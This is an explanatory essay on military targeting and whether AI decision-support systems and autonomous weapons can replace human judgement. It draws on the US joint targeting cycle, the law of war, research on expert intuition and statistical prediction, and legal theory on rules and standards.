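# Whether AI can replace human judgement in war, and what rules would have to take its place

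## How armed forces decide what to attack

Targeting is the military term for choosing what to attack, in what order and with what weapon. Much of it is desk work. Analysts keep files on possible targets (buildings, vehicles, units and people), lawyers and weapons specialists add to the files, and a commander approves some of the targets for attack. Computers have helped with this work for decades, and in recent years armed forces have also begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for it.

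Those people sometimes look up facts, such as the coordinates of a bridge, and at other times use judgement, which here means deciding what to do in a particular case by weighing considerations that no rule fully settles. A rule is an instruction whose conditions someone can check without further evaluation, such as "do not bomb within 500 metres of a hospital". A standard, such as "do not cause excessive harm", requires whoever applies it to evaluate something first. Armed forces use rules and standards side by side, often within the same hour, and following one attack from beginning to end is the easiest way to see where each applies.

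### One strike through the targeting cycle

The United States publishes its targeting procedure, and NATO's is similar. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes a "joint targeting cycle" of six phases. Staffs may overlap the phases and repeat them for as long as the fighting lasts. An invented strike illustrates the procedure. An enemy army is firing rockets at a port that a coalition uses to bring in supplies. Analysts suspect that the enemy stores the rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. There are houses across the street from the warehouse and a clinic 400 metres away.

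**Phase 1, objectives and guidance.** The commander sets an aim, such as stopping the rocket fire within ten days. The accompanying guidance covers which kinds of target come first, how staff must identify them and who may approve what. Staff also choose how they will measure whether the attacks are working. These choices all require judgement. For example, whether to attack the launchers, the crews, the stores or the roads between them depends on what the commander thinks the enemy will do next and how much risk the port is worth.

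In **phase 2, target development**, analysts study the rocket force as a system and ask what would happen if it lost a part. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give them a list of factors to consider: how soon the enemy would feel the loss, how long repairs would take, what reserves exist, and how quickly the enemy could move the work elsewhere. Some answers are facts, such as the size of the building, but others, such as the number of rockets in other stores, are estimates that involve a good deal of guesswork.

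Intelligence agencies outside the command may then check whether the building is what the analysts think it is, an optional step called "vetting". The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of a mistake or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a case is doubtful enough to send. The agencies' reply does not bind the commander. It is meant to clarify the uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

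A board next validates the target by deciding whether attacking the warehouse fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when troops may use force). Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies and other objects that forces may not attack. Finding the clinic on that list takes about as little judgement as any step in the cycle, but it takes judgement to conclude that the warehouse holds rockets from some lorries that come at night and one intercepted telephone call.

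In **phase 3, capabilities analysis**, specialists work out which weapon would have the intended effect. Their models predict the effect from the target's size, shape and hardness and the angle at which the bomb falls. Trained staff then estimate the harm to civilians nearby. This phase resembles calculation more than any other, but people still supply the inputs, such as how many residents to assume are in the houses on a weekday morning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that small changes in circumstances can make the estimates wrong. They also rule out deciding on a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a regional command's criteria, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, who decides whether to strike.

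**In phase 4, the commander decides what to attack.** The warehouse is now on a ranked list, which may contain more targets than the available aircraft can reach. The commander can approve, refuse or change the list. For the warehouse, the commander weighs destroying the rockets against the danger to the families across the street, the need to take aircraft from another task, and perhaps the loss of intelligence if the coalition has been listening to telephones inside the building. These considerations have no common unit, so the decision requires judgement in the full sense.

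By **phase 5, planning and execution**, hours or days may have passed. The aircrew and the operations centre have to confirm that they are looking at the right building, that hitting it still serves the aim and that nothing around it has changed. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Suppose a bus is standing in the yard. It may have brought soldiers, warehouse workers or people fleeing the town, and the crew has a few minutes to judge which.

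A strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how much depends on this check. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, later investigations raised the question of whether outdated intelligence contributed. If it did, somebody needed to doubt the entry in the file, because looking it up again would have returned the same outdated information.

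In phase 6, assessment, analysts study what the bombs did and consider whether to attack again. They can see a hole in the roof in a photograph, but they have to infer whether the enemy can still fire on the port. That inference feeds into the next round of guidance.

The process above is for planned attacks. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff make the same judgements with less time for each. They follow a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), usually within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold them to the same general standards of care but accept that they will know less about the target before they strike.

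### What the law demands of the decision

Three duties from the law of war apply throughout the cycle. The main treaty that sets them out is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States has not ratified it, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff impose duties on American forces in very similar words.

*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it both makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and offers a definite military advantage if destroyed or captured in the circumstances of the moment. A school becomes a military objective when soldiers take up positions in it and may stop being one when they leave, so a list of building types cannot determine which buildings are military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except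 while they take a direct part in hostilities. Who falls under that exception has long been disputed.

*Proportionality* prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", and both the harm and the advantage are forecasts.

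*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid, or at least reduce, civilian harm: verifying the target, choosing a smaller bomb or a better hour, warning residents unless the attack depends on surprise, and calling off the attack if necessary. They come before the proportionality test, which covers only the harm that remains. If the coalition could just as well hit the warehouse when the nearby houses are nearly empty, its commander may not strike in the evening, when more people would die, and argue that destroying the rockets justified the extra deaths.

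Lawyers judge such decisions by the standard of the "reasonable military commander". They ask what a commander with proper training and experience, acting in good faith, could have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The standard allows for haste and confusion, but an honest belief is not enough if no sensible officer would have shared it.

This means a tally of outcomes will not show whether someone decided well, which matters a good deal for machines. If thirty people were sheltering in the warehouse and no feasible check would have revealed them, their deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful. A commander who never asked about civilians may have broken the law even if the whole street happened to be empty. Two reasonable commanders can also read the same folder and disagree without either being at fault.

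### Decision support and autonomous weapons

AI enters this process in two forms. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

The US military's Maven Smart System is a current example of decision support. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports officials' statement that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes. Analysts may have had much longer than that to consider each target, because regional commands keep target files for wars they may have to fight, and analysts could have prepared many of these long before. The figure also doesn't distinguish the targets the software found from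 those it only helped to process.

ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), a trade-press report, describes Maven as a single interface on which users identify targets, weigh their options and track the results. NDTV reports that the software also attaches confidence scores to possible targets, suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and that a human gives the final go-ahead. Maven therefore helps with phases 2, 3, 4 and 6 of the targeting cycle.

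In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to automate steps of the cycle where they could, but added that automation is "not a replacement for human thinking". In their example, a system pulls in weather data by itself, and the person planning the strike may not know how reliable the data are or whether any forecaster has looked at them.

The example of an autonomous weapon is less certain. Outlook India (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. According to the report, operators had directed the drone towards the station, but it apparently selected its exact target there by itself. The evidence comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators, who found a small Nvidia computer and what looked like visual-recognition software in the wreckage.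 They believe the software picked out the propane tanks. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this.

That division of labour shows that whether a system is called "autonomous" is a poor guide to the role of judgement. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use the US Defense Department's definition as their standard case, a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". They point out that it covers missile interceptors and landmines, which armies have had for decades. (The definition that treaty negotiators in Geneva agreed on in 2026 is nearly as broad.) A landmine selects its victim without any judgement. Maven doesn't attack anyone, but its rankings bear on the stages of the cycle where officers are supposed to exercise judgement.

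*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a War on the Rocks commentary, begins by distinguishing a missile that guides itself after launch, which still carries out a human decision, from targeting software, which affects how people reach that decision. It then claims that AI now "reaches the verdict itself". That seems too strong for Maven, since a person still has to approve the strike, but the value of that approval depends on whether the person has the time and knowledge to refuse.

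### Three senses of "replace"

People who disagree about whether AI can replace human judgement in war often mean different things by "replace". They may mean that AI can match the results of human decisions, that it can make decisions for the right reasons, or that it can be held responsible for its decisions. A system may do the first without doing the others, and later sections examine each meaning.

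Matching results is the easiest to measure. If experienced commanders went through 1,000 old target folders and a program approved and refused the same ones in 970 cases, that would be impressive. But commanders disagree among themselves, so the testers must first decide whose answers count. Old folders are also a doubtful guide to an enemy who has since learned to hide rockets somewhere else. And in the remaining 30 cases, the program might have been right and the commanders wrong. Troops may later reach the warehouse and find out whether it held rockets, but they can't find out there whether six dead neighbours were too many.

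A program can also match the decisions of good commanders for bad reasons. It might rule out strikes near clinics only because the clinics in its training images had white roofs, and then fail on a clinic with a grey roof. People are also expected to decide for the right reasons. A commander who destroys a warehouse in a rage has decided badly even if it turns out to have held rockets, and the reasonable commander standard is meant to catch such decisions. Because the reasons matter for both people and machines, a high score on past cases is not enough evidence that a program's judgement is sound.

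After a strike, someone may have to explain the decision to a superior, a court or the victims' families, and may lose a command or go to prison over it. Software can produce an explanation, but it can't be tried or punished. American target vetting already separates advice from responsibility, since intelligence agencies give their view and the commander alone carries the risk. Armed forces could treat a program's advice the same way, however good it became. But an officer who approved targets faster than anyone could read the files on them would still be responsible for every one, and might be unable to explain why a particular target was chosen.

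## What military intuition is and when it is reliable

Many decisions in the targeting cycle take days of desk work, though some are made at a glance. The crew that finds a bus in the warehouse yard may sense that something is wrong before anyone can say what. Soldiers have valued such quick judgements for centuries. Whether a machine could take them over depends on what intuition consists of and how often it is right.

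### Intuition, tacit knowledge and judgement

In *On War*, published in 1832 after his death, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the French phrase *coup d'oeil* ("glance") for military intuition. Because war is full of surprises and information is poor, he thought a commander needed a mind that could still glimpse the truth. The phrase first meant an eye for ground and timing, which mattered most when cavalry dominated battles, and Clausewitz extended it to any quick grasp of a situation. He paired it with resolution, the courage to act on that insight. An officer may have either quality without the other. For example, some see at once that a convoy is hostile but hesitate to attack it.

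In present-day terms, the glance is an intuition, a fast assessment that someone reaches from experience without conscious steps. A good intuition draws on tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled practice but can't fully put into words. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi said in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. His example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how.

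Judgement is the act of weighing and deciding. It often uses intuition but doesn't have to, since a commander can spend a week studying a target folder before deciding. People can also have intuitions without any knowledge behind them, such as when someone who knows nothing about racing feels sure that a horse will win.

Some tacit knowledge can be put into words with enough effort. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers took them through particular cases and drew out a list of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and led to a training course for new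 nurses. Nobody knows how much of a soldier's skill could be put into words this way, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that expert skill rests on hidden rules at all.

### How recognition leads to a decision

The most detailed account of fast expert decisions comes from firefighters. The US Army paid for the research because it wanted to know how people decide under extreme time pressure. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult fires they had fought. The interviews yielded 156 points at which a commander could have done something else. Commanders showed signs of having compared options at fewer than 12 per cent of these points. At more than 80 per cent, they had recognised a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way.

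Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells one of the cases. A lieutenant's crew was hosing flames in the corner of a living room, but the water had no effect. He had them move the hose and try again. He noticed that the room had become much hotter and strangely quiet, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why, about a minute before the floor collapsed.

Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, sets out the "recognition-primed decision" model that came out of the interviews. It runs like this:

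1. The commander takes in the scene and either recognises it as a familiar type or looks for more information.
2. Recognition supplies four things together: the cues to watch, what should happen next, which goals are realistic, and what people usually do in such a case.
3. If events contradict what should happen next, the commander reassesses the situation.
4. Otherwise the commander imagines the usual action playing out. If it would work, they do it. If it would almost work, they adapt it, and if it would fail, they try the next most typical action.

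The commander stops at the first action that seems workable, because the fire grows while they think. The lieutenant reached step 3. He had taken the fire for an ordinary room fire, which water should have weakened, but the heat and quiet didn't match that. The collapse suggests the main fire was under the floor. Klein regards the recognition as intuition and the imagining as analysis, so on his account even very fast decisions are usually a mixture of the two.

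The interviews show how commanders decide but provide much less evidence of how well they decide. The accounts rely on memory, and Klein and colleagues admit that they often had to infer the alternatives themselves, because the officers rarely felt that they were choosing between options. A later experiment provides some evidence of quality. The first moves that occurred to chess players were much better than chance, although chess players can see all of their opponent's pieces. Armies adopted the model despite this limited evidence. According to Klein, it strongly influenced a section on intuitive decisions in the US Army's manual on command and control, and a planning method derived from it became the basis for tactical decisions in the Swedish armed forces.

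### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the failures of expert intuition, while Klein spent much of his studying its successes. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper in 2009, but they mostly agreed. Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up something in memory, which supplies the answer.

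An intuition therefore deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A regular environment can still involve uncertainty, as in poker, where good players find favourable bets even though they lose many hands. Buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, so Kahneman and Klein would trust a fire commander's feeling that a floor is unsafe. They wouldn't trust a trader's feeling about a share, because its price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

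Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

People can't tell from the inside whether an intuition is a trained perception or a lucky guess, because both may feel equally certain. A job title isn't a safe guide either. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters and poor performance among intelligence analysts and personnel selectors. Many professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and no better than beginners at others. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers since the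 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions. Those conditions therefore have to be checked for each task.

Intuition is fairly reliable for **spotting roadside bombs**. Whoever buries a bomb has to disturb the ground and hide a wire or a receiver, and may warn the neighbours, so fresh soil or a market street without children can be a sign of one. A patrol that drives the same road for months learns how it normally looks, and engineers who investigate a suspicious heap can tell the patrol whether it was right. However, patrols don't hear about the bombs they drove past that failed to explode. Bombers also adapt. Once they see patrols stopping for fresh soil, they may hide bombs in drainpipes instead, and a sergeant's intuition becomes outdated while he remains just as confident in it.

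**Identifying a fighter from a drone feed** only partly meets the conditions for reliable intuition. An experienced analyst can learn to tell a rifle from a shovel, since rifles look much alike and people can check the answer. It is harder to learn to tell whether the man with the rifle is a fighter, a guard or a farmer, because the cues depend on local custom and there may be nobody on the ground after a strike to find out who he was. If the unit then records the unidentified dead as fighters, its records will seem to confirm the analysts' judgement even when they were wrong.

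Neither condition holds for **judging an enemy's resolve**, such as whether the army firing rockets at the port would give up after losing its store. Wars are few and differ from one another, the answer may take years to arrive, and nobody finds out what the enemy would have done under a different plan. Kahneman and Klein point to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which experienced experts did no better at long-range prediction than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that long-range political forecasting is itself impossible. A general may still have to act on a guess, but confidence and thirty years' service don't make that guess much better than anyone else's.

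### When formulas beat experts

A machine might do better than people even where people do badly. The classic evidence is a 1954 review by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. It covered about twenty studies that compared how well experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted such things as success at university and violent behaviour. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the experts had.

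Meehl attributed this partly to neglect of base rates. A base rate is the share of a population that belongs to the category sought. If one man in a thousand in a district is a bomber, most men who walk suspiciously are still innocent, but people absorbed in the details of one man's behaviour tend to forget how rare bombers are.

Experts are also inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians personality-test profiles from a pool of 861 psychiatric patients and asked them to tell the psychotic patients from the neurotic ones. He fitted a formula to each clinician's answers and tried it on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it gave the same answer to the same profile every time.

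In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he came to know each of them. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt that he knew each candidate he assessed.

This carries over to some military decisions better than others. Choosing officers and predicting which lorries will break down are good candidates for a formula, because there are many similar cases and someone eventually records what happened. Telling fighters from civilians is a weaker candidate, because the record of who was which is often missing or wrong. An enemy can also work out what the formula looks for and stop doing it, which psychiatric patients had little reason to attempt. There is no agreed answer to how many civilian deaths are excessive, so neither a formula nor a commander can be scored on that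 judgement.

The experts Meehl studied were also easy to outperform, since clinical psychologists are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Meehl's result therefore gives little reason to think that a short formula would have led the lieutenant to pull his crew out of the house.

Goldberg's method may also apply to military command. A program fitted to one commander's past decisions would remove the variation caused by fatigue, but it would keep any mistake that the commander makes every time.

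### How people get it wrong

Military officers make serious mistakes, sometimes with excellent equipment. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the most technologically advanced cruisers in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking aircraft. Arguments about military AI often overlook such mistakes and compare the machine with an ideal officer.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009, when his platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet hit one Ranger and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

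Ramos's sources all agreed, but they may not have been independent, since men who have just heard that the enemy is close tend to see the enemy in anything that moves. Kahneman and Klein note that flimsy, repetitive evidence makes people overconfident because it is so consistent. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped, but he wants a human to keep the decision in close combat because people can infer what a child crouching by a road is doing. That may be true, though his own story is poor evidence for it. It is better evidence about responsibility, because he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his.

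The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 was a slower failure. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport. US forces expected another attack and followed a Toyota by drone for about eight hours. Analysts read the driver's errands as a bomber's preparations and took the containers he loaded for explosives. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The containers held water, which a sharper camera would not have shown. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. The Pentagon first defended the strike and then admitted the mistake. An Air Force review found no breach of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

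Danielson, Conway and Vonasch cite reporting on that strike in *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024) and ask whether people assume that unknown bystanders are enemies. They ran five studies with 2,204 members of the public. In the basic scenario, a US pilot in Iraq can bomb a farmhouse containing a man who makes chemical weapons for the Islamic State group (ISIS), but a second person inside would also die. Participants were asked whether the pilot should bomb the farmhouse.

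| Study | Participants | What varied | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (2016) | 464, US | Who the bystander was | Should fire: 24.2% if an innocent farmer, 58.5% if unidentified, 77.9% if an ISIS soldier | w = 0.47 |
| 1b (2020) | 271, US | As in 1a | 49% would fire if unidentified | w = 0.43 (calculated from the reported test) |
| 1c (2021) | 93, US | Nothing: always unidentified | 61% thought the bystander was in ISIS; average estimate of the chance 57.6% | d = 0.32 |
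| 2 (2020) | 297, US | Stated chance that the bystander was in ISIS | 40% would fire at even odds, 30.3% at zero | Odds of a yes rose about 2% per percentage point |
| 3 (2020) | 203, US | Real or fictional war | No significant difference | w = 0.11 |
| 4 (2022) | 579, US | Bystander's sympathies and nationality | Sympathies mattered, nationality did not | w = 0.48 and 0.03 |
| 5 (2022) | 297, UK | As in 1a | 32.5% would fire if unidentified | w = 0.35 |

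By convention, researchers call a *w* of about 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, and a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The bystander's identity therefore made a big difference to the Americans, and most of them treated a stranger more like a soldier than like a farmer. The assumption of guilt was weaker, since the average estimate of 57.6 per cent is only slightly above even, and even odds are not obviously wrong or right for someone sharing a farmhouse with a weapons maker. A supplementary study that varied how close the bystander was to the target found no effect. In study 1c, those who would fire put the chance of guilt at 71 per cent on average, and those who would not put it at 46 per cent. Either believing the bystander was guilty led people to fire, or it helped them excuse firing.

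British participants were not significantly more or less willing to bomb the unidentified person than any other bystander, and only 37 per cent thought the person was in ISIS. This comparison is weak because only 43 people saw the unidentified version. Danielson and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two countries may be explained by Americans' greater support for "total war", the view that a whole enemy nation is a legitimate target.

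None of this is direct evidence about soldiers. Trained police show less racial bias than civilians in shooting experiments, which suggests that training helps, but the 2016 study found some evidence that participants with military ties were more willing to fire on the stranger. The Kabul strike and Ramos's firefight don't give an error rate either. Anyone who claims that a targeting program makes fewer mistakes than people would need to know how many mistakes people make, and nobody has a reliable count for the hardest task, telling fighters from civilians.

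### If prediction gets cheaper

The economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) that people would matter more if machines became better at assessment. Their argument, which they developed in the journal article *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), has four premises.

First, recent progress in AI has been in prediction, which in statistics means filling in missing information. Recognising a tank in a photograph is prediction in this sense, and so is forecasting where the tank will be tomorrow.

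They then divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "judgement" to mean saying what the possible outcomes are worth, such as how bad it is to hit a bus full of families compared with letting the rockets go. This is narrower than weighing a whole case.

The third premise comes from economics. When a good gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Cheaper bread, for example, raises the demand for butter. When predictions get cheaper, demand therefore rises for people who can say what the predictions are for.

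Lastly, Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that people in war can seldom decide in advance how much each outcome is worth. When that is possible, one judgement covers thousands of cases and a machine can do the rest. They expect this in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. In combat, data are usually poor and goals disputed, so someone, often a junior soldier far from headquarters, must judge cases as they arise. An enemy will deliberately make this harder by poisoning the data or presenting targets that are morally awkward to attack.

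If all four premises hold, human judgement becomes more valuable, but armed forces could still use more AI without adding more human judgement. Given the pace of the Maven-assisted strikes on Iran, it is unclear how much judgement went into each one. Officers who rely on the software may also lose the practice that keeps their own judgement good.

A deeper objection is that prediction and judgement cannot be cleanly separated. Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that planning and running operations involve both. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Can Lead to Better Predictions* reports that Goldfarb, at a seminar, defined judgement as anything that affects a decision "other than prediction or data". On that definition machines can never take over judgement, because whatever they learn to do will count as prediction. If a program forecast what a good commander would decide, as Goldberg's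 formulas did for clinicians, it would appear to exercise judgement, but its output would still count as prediction.

Klein's model supports the same conclusion. A fire commander who recognises a situation grasps the likely course of events, the realistic goals and the usual action together, rather than receiving a forecast and then attaching values to it. An officer who sees "fighter, 87 per cent" on a screen gets only the forecast. That figure also depends on people's earlier judgements about what counts as a fighter, which past cases to show the program and how to label the doubtful ones. So Goldfarb and Lindsay may be right that judgement can't disappear, but some of it may move from the officer who approves the strike to an engineer who labelled photographs two years earlier.

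## What a machine needs written down

An engineer labelling photographs needs instructions about which people to label as fighters. A new soldier gets instructions too, but they can be short because the sergeant relies on the soldier to understand their purpose. A sentry can follow the order "Watch the road and stop anyone suspicious," but a program can't until somebody has described what suspicious people look like. Lawyers were considering how much people have to spell out in advance, and what goes wrong when they try, long before anyone built a targeting system.

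### Rules, standards and open texture

Rules and standards differ in how much evaluation they require, but Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act. A court supplies much of the content of a standard, such as "drive with care", afterwards. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so on Kaplow's economic analysis a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

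A targeting program may assess thousands of similar cases a day, which favours rules set in advance. It also can't wait for a court to decide what "excessive" means. If an armed force wants software to apply "not excessive", someone has to decide beforehand what counts as excessive, or the software has to refer that question to a person.

People often complain that rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should. Kaplow connects this problem with how simple the law is, and separates it from the question of timing. A rule with twenty exceptions may fit its purpose better than a short one. Length is no obstacle to a computer, but that doesn't mean a long enough rule would fit perfectly.

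The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to doubt that. His example, from 1958, was a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as roller skates. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this "open texture" and traced it to two human limits. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and until a new one turns up they haven't decided what they want to do about it. People who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have weighed the quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

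Hart also observed that general rules work only because most people can recognise particular things as instances of the classes the rules cover. Programmers have to build that ability into a machine separately.

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller answered Hart with two harder cases. In one, a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. In the other, a railway station forbids sleeping, to stop people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) prefers the second example, because people can argue about whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, but the passenger is plainly asleep. The rule covers him when it shouldn't, and a more careful definition of sleeping wouldn't change that. The rule also misses a man who has spread out his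 blankets for the night but is still awake.

Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Schauer thinks this goes too far. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought of the vehicle rule, so its words must mean something by themselves. In the later *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), Schauer also rejects Hart's inference that legal rules must always stay open to unwritten exceptions. If he is right, a legal system can choose whether officials may depart from a rule that gives a foolish result. With software, somebody has to make that choice, because a program will apply its rule to the sleeping passenger every time unless its designers allow it, or a person supervising it, to depart from the rule.

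### Five decisions behind "attack armed men"

Suppose the coalition defending the port sends a drone to the area around the enemy's rocket warehouse with the order "attack armed men". Four men there have guns: a sentry at the warehouse, a farmer who keeps a rifle to guard against thieves, a town policeman, and an army medic, who is allowed to carry a light weapon to defend himself and his patients. Of the four, the coalition may normally attack only the sentry, but the order covers them all. It also fails to cover the sentry's colleague, who has leaned his rifle against a wall while he eats.

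Before the drone can act on this order, or on a better one, somebody has to fix five things:

1. **The category**, meaning whom the force actually wants to attack. "Armed men" is probably a rough substitute for "enemy fighters", and the law has its own tests for who belongs in that group.
2. **The observable evidence.** A camera can't see membership of an army. It can pick up a rifle-shaped object, a uniform, a location or a way of moving, and each of these is a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for what the force wants to know.
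3. **The threshold**, the score or probability above which the drone may attack.
4. **The exceptions**, such as medics, people who surrender and fighters too badly wounded to go on fighting.
5. **The default**, or what the drone does when the evidence is poor or it loses contact with its operator.

The obvious way to improve the order is to add evidence and exceptions. Each addition rescues someone and leaves a new gap.

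| Order | Sentry | Farmer | Policeman | Medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack armed men | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Attack armed men in enemy uniform | Attack | Spare, unless he wears an old army jacket | Attack if his uniform looks military | Attack |
| The same, except anyone with a red cross or red crescent | Attack | As above | As above | Spare if the camera can see his armband |
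| The same, and only at the warehouse | Attack until he walks home | Spare, unless he delivers food there in that jacket | Spare, unless he calls there | As above |

The enemy could get around the last version by dressing its sentries in civilian clothes. If the coalition then dropped the uniform requirement, the farmer would again be in danger whenever he delivered food.

The threshold also affects who is attacked. Suppose a program scores the sentry at 0.93 in daylight and 0.74 at dusk, when his rifle could be mistaken for a pole, and scores the farmer at 0.85 on the day he wears the jacket. With a threshold of 0.8, the drone would attack the farmer but not the sentry at dusk. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would spare the farmer, but the drone would miss more sentries.

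The default is easy to forget because it matters only when something else has failed. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, which suggests holding fire. But suppose an operator approves an attack on the sentry and the radio link fails ten seconds later, just as the medic arrives and kneels beside him. Nobody can call the drone off if it carries on, but if it always stops when the link fails, the enemy can protect its sentries with a radio jammer.

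Soldiers face the same five questions, but they can leave some open until they meet the farmer and ask him what he is doing.

### Dreyfus's argument against rules

Anyone who works through such cases may suspect that the corrections never end. Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who denied that experts follow hidden rules, built an argument on that suspicion in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He and his brother Stuart later extended it into a theory of how people acquire skills, partly through research for the US Air Force. In outline, it goes like this:

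1. The AI programs of the time worked by applying explicit rules to explicitly stated facts.
2. Nobody can apply a rule before picking out the facts that matter. A rule about rifles is little use to someone who hasn't noticed that the man with the rifle is a guest at a wedding.
3. Which facts matter depends on the situation. A further rule for picking them out would need another rule for when to use it, and so on without end.
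4. People escape this regress because they have bodies and grew up among other people, which gives them a sense of what matters. That sense isn't a further set of facts and rules.
5. Beginners may follow rules, like a learner driver who changes gear at a set speed, but experts respond directly to the whole situation.
6. A program that has only rules and facts therefore can't match an expert.

The regress in step 3 is a serious difficulty and fits Hart's remark that rules depend on an ability to recognise instances. Step 5 goes beyond the evidence, since researchers wrote down many of the signs that the neonatal nurses relied on. Step 6 assumes that a machine has to work as people do to match their results, but in 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Chess was a favourable case, however, because its rules settle in advance which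 facts matter, and nothing does that for a street in wartime.

Another reply is to abandon step 1 and use machine learning. Engineers can build a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, without writing a sorting rule or describing what to look for, such as a rifle. They collect thousands of photographs, label each "armed" or "unarmed", and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels.

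Dreyfus accepted that such networks escaped his objection to rules, but he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do. In the early 1990s the brothers retold a story about an army network that learned to find tanks in photographs of woodland. The network failed on new pictures because the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, and it had learned the difference in light. The story may well be a legend, but this kind of fault does occur, and engineers now routinely test for it.

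### Where the choices went

A classifier removes the need to write a rule for recognising armed men, but people still make the decisions that the rule would have contained.

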